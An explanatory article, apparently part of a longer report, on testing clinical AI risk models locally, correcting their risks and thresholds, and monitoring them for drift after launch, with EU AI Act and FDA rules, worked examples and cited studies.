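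Even an established score can be used with the wrong threshold. Collins and colleagues cite an outside test in which the Framingham score for heart disease overestimated risk in men of all ages. At the treatment thresholds then in use, the score had no net benefit, meaning the gain from treating the right people did not outweigh the harm of treating the wrong ones.

The threshold that looks best in one group of patients will usually do slightly worse in the next, so the hospital should check it on later patients. The counts may also be wrong if nurses take alerts less seriously after receiving many of them.

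### Correct the risks

A system's probabilities may be too high or too low for local patients. If only the base rate differs, the odds calculation from the discussion of distribution shift can correct them. For example, a model built where 20% of patients have a condition might give a 40% risk to a patient at a hospital where 5% have it.

1. The patient's predicted odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.667.
2. The base-rate odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 in the training data and 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.0526 at the hospital.
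3. The corrected odds are 0.667 × 0.0526 ÷ 0.25 = 0.140.
4. The corrected risk is 0.140 ÷ 1.140, or about 12%.

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, about 0.21, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But the threshold has to change, because a threshold of 10% on the corrected risks flags the same patients as one of about 35% on the uncorrected risks. A hospital that corrects the risks but keeps its old threshold will flag far fewer people than it intended.

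The correction can be badly wrong if the model already accounts for the reason the condition is rarer. Suppose old patients have a 40% risk and younger ones 4% at both hospitals, and the model uses age. At the first hospital, 16 of every 36 patients are old, which makes the base rate 20%. At the second, only one in 36 is old, and the base rate is 5%. An old patient at the second hospital still has a 40% risk, so correcting it to 12% would make a patient in danger look fairly safe.

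To help avoid this mistake, the hospital can average the uncorrected predictions for its own patients and compare the result with the share who turn out to have the condition. In the example with older and younger patients, both figures are 5%, so the predictions need no correction on average. If the predictions averaged well above 5%, they would probably need some correction.

Multiplying all the odds by one number can't correct predictions that are too extreme, even when ill patients look the same in both places. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average it overestimated the risk, and its predictions were too close to 0 or 100%. The multiplication would fix only the overestimate. To fix the other fault, statisticians have to make the predictions less extreme by an amount they estimate from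 local outcomes, which takes more cases.

### Try it with staff, then measure the outcome

A pilot on one or two wards can show whether staff notice the alerts, believe them and can do anything useful in response. Youssef and colleagues point out that different teams may act differently on the same recommendation. Accuracy tests on the model alone don't measure how people act on its output, as the study of medical chatbots showed.

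A pilot will usually be too small to show whether patients benefit. A randomised trial would need about 6,000 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the sepsis death rate from 20% to 18%. Few hospitals could enrol that many alone. They could instead measure something the alert affects more directly, such as the time to antibiotics. This would take fewer patients, but faster treatment doesn't prove that more people survive.

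*Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, a systematic review, gives two common reasons why machine learning has failed in hospitals: the model did not carry over to a new setting, or nobody could show that it brought a meaningful benefit. A silent run can detect only the first problem, so several hospitals could run a trial together, switching the alerts on at different times as the wards in the SCREEN trial did.

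### Does success elsewhere count as proof?

Collins and colleagues want people to test a model separately in each population where they will use it. They think good results in many places make success in an untested one more likely, though never certain. They warn against testing models on whatever data happen to be available, because the results can be misleading.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local test before any hospital uses a model, because results vary so much between places. For the model of COVID-19 deaths, the 24 tests suggest that the AUROC at a new place would probably be between 0.63 and 0.87. The number of deaths could range from about a quarter of the predicted number to almost twice that number. Even a model that had done well in dozens of places could fail in the next.

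These positions are closer than they sound. Van Calster co-wrote the paper by Collins and colleagues, which also accepts that nobody can prove a model is always valid. Both papers criticise journals that demand an external test in every article about a new model, because researchers can meet this demand with one favourable result or a test too small to be informative.

Youssef and colleagues make the more radical proposal of replacing external validation with local tests, which each hospital would run before using a model and repeat at intervals. They argue that many models depend on how a particular hospital works as well as on biology, so they would want an explanation if a model for predicting readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Futoma and colleagues had already questioned whether models should be expected to work everywhere, in *The myth of generalisability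 in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (2020).

This is a good argument for local testing but a weaker one for giving up external tests, because some models do work at new sites. Duke's Sepsis Watch did well at Summa Health, and version 2 of Epic's alarm did well around Boston without local training.

A local test can also miss a weakness that an outside test would expose. Van Calster and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that had an AUROC of 0.78 on held-out X-rays. When researchers compared patients with similar personal traits and hospital details, such as the model of scanner, the AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Such a network could pass a silent run at a hospital that used its scanners in the same way, then fail when the hospital changed its routine. A test at a hospital that used its scanners differently would give some warning.

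So a hospital needs external tests to help it decide which models are worth trying, and a local test to check whether the one it chooses works on its own patients.

### What if a hospital is too small?

Local testing is hard for small hospitals. A hospital that admits 2,000 patients a year, 2% of whom develop sepsis, would need two and a half years to collect 100 cases. It may also not employ anyone who could analyse them.

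Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data can help adapt a model, and that a silent run can supply data where a hospital has no suitable records. They cite a COVID-19 project that did this. Small samples may be enough to correct the average risk, which is a single number. But 20 cases leave a very wide range of possible values for sensitivity, as the earlier calculation showed.

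Another proposal is federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together by exchanging the model's parameters instead of patients' records. *Machine learning-based delirium prediction in surgical in-patients* suggests that this could produce tools that are easier to share between hospitals. Small hospitals could similarly pool their test results by sharing only their counts of right and wrong alerts. The pooled result could still hide a hospital where the model does badly. Accuracy can vary widely even within one organisation, as it did for Epic's deterioration tool.

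A hospital could also train a simpler model on its own data. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports that in intensive care, simple models trained only on local data often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere. This is useful for a medium-sized hospital, but a hospital without enough cases to test a model probably can't train one either, because that also takes many cases.

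Small hospitals will therefore have to rely more on results from elsewhere. Suppose a model has caught about 80% of cases at 30 similar hospitals and catches 14 of 20 in a small hospital's silent run. Chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in five, so the hospital could reasonably go ahead with care. If the model caught only six of the 20, its success elsewhere would not justify switching it on. Hospitals that are least able to run their own tests have the greatest need for external ones, which is another reason to keep doing external tests.

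### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that assess people's claims to welfare, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission publishes the Act online article by article, and four of the articles bear directly on use in new places:

- *Article 9* requires developers to test a system before they sell it, against measures and thresholds they have set in advance.
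- *Article 10* requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to take account of the place and circumstances of use, as far as the system's purpose requires.
- *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions.
- *Article 26* covers the organisation that uses the system. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative.

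*Recital 122*, a note in the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes the data duty easier to meet. Authorities should presume that a system complies with the relevant part of the rules on data if its developers trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting where people will use it.

Article 26 doesn't require a hospital to measure a system's accuracy on its own patients before using it. A hospital could follow the instructions, supply suitable data and still discover only later that the threshold was wrong for its patients.

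None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, such as welfare decisions, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product laws protect people well enough that some of the duties on these products can be relaxed.

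There is a large exception for older systems. If a developer puts a system on the market before the duties begin, the duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Under the European Union regulation, one lawfully sold copy is enough to qualify for the exception, and the developer can go on selling the same design. A company could therefore keep selling an unchanged system to new hospitals for years, even though a system can fail in a new place without any change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

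Until then, the existing Medical Device Regulation applies to medical software in Europe. De Hond and colleagues criticise its wording because it requires developers to take account of "validation" without specifying what kind. They want it to specify the period, the patients and the environment in which people will use the software.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before companies sell them. But the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the agency regulates only some health care AI as medical devices. A hospital therefore can't assume the FDA has examined every tool it buys.

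The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices asks companies for objective evidence that a device performs predictably and reliably in its intended use, according to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, from the law firm Fenwick. The word "validation" can cause confusion. *FDA issues draft guidance*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, explains that AI developers often use it to mean preparing data or tuning a model, whereas the FDA uses it to mean confirming that the finished product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use.

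The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software was still a draft when Chen reviewed it in May (*FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA has placed the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority group in its plans. Such guidance isn't binding, so even the final version won't require every company to test at a set number of hospitals.

FDA authorisation is weak evidence that a device will work at a particular hospital. George Siontis and colleagues studied the public evidence for all 903 AI devices then on the agency's list, and warned that a device developed and tested in one country might not do as well in another with different patients (reported in RAPS, 2025). A hospital considering such a device should ask the company where it tested the device and on whom, and then test it on the hospital's own patients without using the results in their care.

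## How can a failure be noticed after an algorithm is in use?

A test before launch shows how well a system works at that time. Drift may later make it much worse or hardly affect it. Staff can notice a decline only if they keep checking. The best way to check depends on how soon they learn the true outcomes and on whether anyone acts on the predictions.

### How much does performance change over time?

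Vela and colleagues tested 128 combinations of a model and a dataset from several fields, and performance declined over time in 91% of them. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which cites the study, warns that this figure isn't an estimate of how many pathology tools will get worse. The figure also doesn't measure how large the declines were.

Studies of single systems have more mixed results. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than 5 million patients a year by their risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020. For the highest-risk tenth of patients, they found no significant change between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, the positive predictive value had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the higher false positive rate meant about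 18,000 more false alarms.

The score still flagged about 48% of the patients who died or entered hospital, the same share as in 2016. It also still flagged a tenth of all patients, but the share who died or entered hospital had fallen from 3.8% to 3.0%. That fall accounts for nearly all of the drop in positive predictive value. Kolla and colleagues associate the drift mainly with COVID-19, but the pandemic can't explain all of it. About two-thirds of the drop appeared in the scores from December 2019, and most of the 90 days after those scores had passed before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals.

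The change was larger at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used records of 409,307 emergency visits to simulate a model that forecasts how many children will need a bed each day. Without retraining, the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Its average daily error rose from 2.7 beds to 10.6, while the hospital admitted about 38 children a day.

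Staff who watched only the AUROC would have missed the failure in a similar simulation of emergency admissions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.860 in the training data and an average of 0.875 over the next six years, while the bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 is unfairly low because it comes from the data used to fit the model, but an error of 7.42 beds is still large. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes the same pattern in models of sudden kidney failure over nine years.

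Other models have kept performing well on later data. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested models of sepsis, delirium and kidney failure at two German hospitals on data up to 2021. They found no significant change in AUROC from year to year. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to affect the models' usefulness for decisions. Many of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health software company. They also cite a hospital elsewhere that switched off its sepsis alert system after alerts more than doubled during the pandemic.

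A model trained on old data can still perform well. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models that predict death in intensive care in Hong Kong, each trained on a single year of data between 2008 and 2017 and tested on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had the lowest AUROC, 0.852, and the highest was 0.881. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, every model's AUROC declined only slightly over time.

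### Five ways to watch a system

| Method | What it catches | How soon | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare predictions with outcomes | Poor ranking, wrong risks, unsuitable thresholds | Hours to years, depending on the outcome | Finding the true outcome for unflagged cases too |
| Have experts check a random sample | Missed cases and false alarms | Days or weeks | Experts' time |
| Track inputs | New equipment, missing data, different patients | The same day | Investigating harmless changes |
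| Track alerts and overrides | Broken connections, sudden surges, ignored alerts | A day to a week | Working out what a change means |
| Collect complaints | Mistakes that users can see | Whenever somebody reports one | Investigating each report |

Outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they can be slow to arrive. The Perth hospital knows within about a day which children it admitted, but the veterans' score can't be checked for 90 days, and a lender may wait months to learn who has stopped repaying.

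Expert review is useful when outcomes would not otherwise be recorded. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that, if software reports some X-rays without a radiologist, radiologists should read a random selection of those it classified as normal. Google's eye-screening programme in India used a similar check on about 1% of its patients. Even if radiologists find no mistakes in a sample of 300 "normal" X-rays, though, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Among 20,000 such X-rays a year, that would mean 200 patients with missed disease.

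Simple checks, such as counting how often an algorithm runs, can expose serious faults. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly count fell to zero for two of them. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, a change to the computer systems had disconnected the algorithm. An accuracy check couldn't have found either fault, because there were no new results to check.

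Changes in how people use a system can be harder to interpret. The Mayo team noticed a surge in responses to one algorithm's results and traced it to a new user who was responding to the wrong algorithm. If doctors start overriding more alerts, the alerts may have become worse, or the doctors may be tired of them.

Complaints give details that counts omit, but a pattern may appear only after many complaints. Specialists at Mayo reported failures of an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck, and each failure looked different. An annual review found that most of the failures involved a new type of CT scanner, whose large images and thin slices caused the problem. When the algorithm failed, the specialists' work took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm while developers built a new model.

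Users can complain only about mistakes they notice, and a nurse won't notice an alert that should have appeared but didn't. Yet many hospitals rely on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

### Does a change in the inputs mean harm?

Because outcomes arrive late, many organisations watch for changes in the inputs instead. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can mislead, using the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave.

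Suppose recorded listening drops. Subscribers may be listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. Or the software that matches listening records to accounts may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. The data could look the same either way, but a real drop may call for retraining the algorithm, and a matching failure for repairing the software.

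Leest and colleagues propose a way to estimate the harm before the new outcomes are known:

1. Take older cases with known outcomes.
2. Reproduce the current data fault in them. If age is now missing for 60% of subscribers, delete it for 60% of the older cases.
3. Reweight these cases to resemble the current subscribers, using only data that the fault hasn't affected.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

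Repeating the test without the fault gives an estimate of how much a repair would help.

The researchers measured the model's performance by its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. When they simulated a real change in behaviour, reweighting alone estimated the score to within 0.01. But when they simulated a failed match for half the records, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed.

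They then followed the subscriber model through twelve simulated weeks with several faults at once. In week 6, a failed match with the user profiles affected many records, but repairing it would have helped little, while correcting the payment data would have helped most. In week 8, the method missed a sharp decline when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The true outcomes would have revealed the decline, but only 37 days later.

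The method is a promising way to decide which faults to repair first. However, the researchers created the faults themselves, and in most of the tests they assumed that staff had already identified them. Like any reweighting, it also misses changes in the relation between facts and outcomes, so it can't replace checking outcomes.

### When treatment makes a good alarm look wrong

Checking outcomes can also mislead if staff act on the predictions, as with the eviction model in the first section. Successful treatment can lower an alarm's apparent sensitivity and positive predictive value. Suppose an alarm flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 50 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, and so would 20 of the other 900. Staff treat everyone the alarm flags and prevent 30 of the 50 cases. The alarm's apparent sensitivity then falls from 71% (50 of 70) to 50% (20 of 40), and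 its positive predictive value falls from 50% to 20%.

| | Without extra treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 50 ÷ 70 = 71% | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 20% |

The alarm has helped 30 people, but an analyst who looked only at the records might recommend switching it off. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this problem with a published hospital model. The model's AUROC fell as treatment became more common and more effective, although its predictions did not change.

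A hospital could hide the alerts for a random group of patients and measure accuracy on that group, so that the alerts don't affect the outcomes. This is hard to justify once staff depend on the alerts. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes treatment prevented and add them back. In the example, adding 30 cases restores both figures. The correction depends on the estimated effect of treatment, which may be wrong if treated and untreated patients differ in ways nobody recorded. The method also works only for systems that make one prediction per patient, so it wouldn't suit Epic's sepsis alarm.

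*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) suggests a simpler check, which is to record how often clinicians follow the recommendations. If they nearly always do, an apparent loss of accuracy may mean that treatment is preventing the deterioration the algorithm predicted. The hospital can also track the unflagged patients, since the alarm hasn't changed their care. If more than the usual 20 in 900 deteriorate, treatment prompted by the alarm can't be the reason, but the alarm may be missing more cases or the condition may have become more common.

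### How many cases does it take?

Suppose a system has caught 90% of cases, and a hospital wants to know if its sensitivity falls to 80%. It wants at most a 5% chance of a false warning if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance (called the power) of noticing a real fall of that size. The standard approximation is:

cases needed = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

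The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. All 69 patients must truly have the condition, so at a base rate of 4%, the hospital has to find out whether each of about 69 ÷ 0.04 = 1,725 patients has it. These must include patients the system didn't flag, because staff who check only flagged patients will never find the cases it missed.

A hospital that sees 10,000 such patients a year would have 69 cases in about nine weeks. A clinic that sees 500 would need nearly three and a half years. The hospital would need just as long to check a group that makes up 5% of its patients. After that long, the earliest cases would be too old to show how the system works now.

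Smaller declines take far more cases to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 253 cases among 6,325 patients. Detecting a fall to 60% would take only about 13 cases, which the small clinic would see in eight months. A small clinic can therefore notice a large decline on its own, but to notice a moderate one it has to pool results with similar clinics or rely on the developer, while watching its own inputs and alert counts for obvious faults.

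Frequent checks also make false warnings more likely. If a hospital tests a separate batch of cases every month, with a 5% chance of a false warning each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false warning in a year. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes statistical process control, a method borrowed from factories that sets limits around the normal variation so that staff investigate only results outside them. Wider limits produce fewer false warnings but delay real ones.

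### Decide in advance who acts, and when

A warning is of little use if nobody is responsible for responding to it. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, staff at most of the institutions described improvised monitoring. An official at one large medical centre recalled that the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier, so it began with yearly checks.

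*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and technical stability, while the organisations using a professional tool check that it fits safely into their work. This division is sensible because a developer can compare many sites but can't see a nurse ignoring an alert. Each organisation still needs a named person who reads the results and has the authority to switch the system off.

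*Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* recommends choosing two or three conditions that automatically trigger a review, and a standing group to carry it out. *High Time for Pathology AI* would have separate thresholds for a warning and a stop. For the system in the last example, the plan might read:

- Investigate the same day if the system produces no scores, or if the number of alerts doubles.
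- Review the system within two weeks if it caught 57 or fewer of the last 69 confirmed cases.
- Switch it off at once if a fault is putting patients in danger, and return to a written procedure that staff have practised.

The remedy should match the cause. A broken data feed needs repair, and training a new model on the broken data could make things worse. If the system still ranks patients well but its risk estimates are too high or low, correcting the estimates or moving the threshold may be enough. Retraining makes more sense when the ranking has worsened. If the system fails only on one scanner or one group of patients, the hospital can stop using it there. Mayo withdrew one of the two algorithms that had stopped running because another model already did the same job.

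*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating all the tests done before launch whenever developers update a model. Hospitals should also keep the old version, so that they can restore it if the new one does worse.

### When retraining helps, and when it backfires

In the Perth simulation, the model retrained weekly had an average error of 2.6 beds over five years, compared with 7.7 for the model that was never retrained. Monthly retraining did about as well, with an error of 2.7 beds. A full retraining would take about five minutes on the hospital's research computers.

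But this was a favourable case, because the hospital quickly learns whether a child was admitted and the forecast isn't meant to influence which children doctors admit. When a prediction does influence treatment, retraining can make a mistake permanent.

Balcarcel and colleagues give an invented example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model predicts that a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of surviving. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone below 10%, so such patients go without it and die. A new model trained on these deaths predicts a 0% chance. Its predictions match the records, but no one can tell from them how many patients would have survived with ECMO, or whether better machines have improved their chances.

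Retraining can also make a real danger look harmless, as in the earlier blood result example. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* gives a similar warning. Before retraining, developers therefore need to know who received treatment and whether the model influenced that choice. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that predict what would happen under a particular treatment. Such models ideally need data from randomised trials, which hospitals often don't have.

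### Rules after launch

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to monitor it according to the developer's instructions, so how closely a hospital has to check depends largely on those instructions. If an organisation has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend its use.

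These duties won't apply before December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers of medical software to collect data on its performance after sale and to report serious incidents.

In the United States, a company that wants to keep updating a medical AI product can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes the intended changes and how the company will retrain and test the model. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. This suits models that need regular retraining, but the company has to anticipate the changes when it writes the plan.

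The FDA's rules for monitoring performance in real use are less settled. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how companies and hospitals should measure this performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

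### How many hospitals check?

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 79% of American hospitals using predictive models said they evaluated or monitored at least some of them after launch, and 58% said they did so for all or most. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* wrongly gives the 58% as the share that did any monitoring.

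These figures may still overstate how well hospitals check their algorithms. Only 51% of hospitals answered the survey, and those with better oversight may have been more likely to reply. The results also don't show how good the checks were, so a hospital that looked at one accuracy figure a year could be counted the same as one that reviewed its alerts every week.

There is little published evidence on what works. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies of how clinical AI was evaluated or monitored after development. Few of these followed systems in live use, and those that did were mostly in radiology and in rich countries. Hospitals may well do more monitoring than they publish, but in the 2024 survey, 18% of the hospitals using predictive models answered "don't know" when asked whether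 they checked the models after launch.
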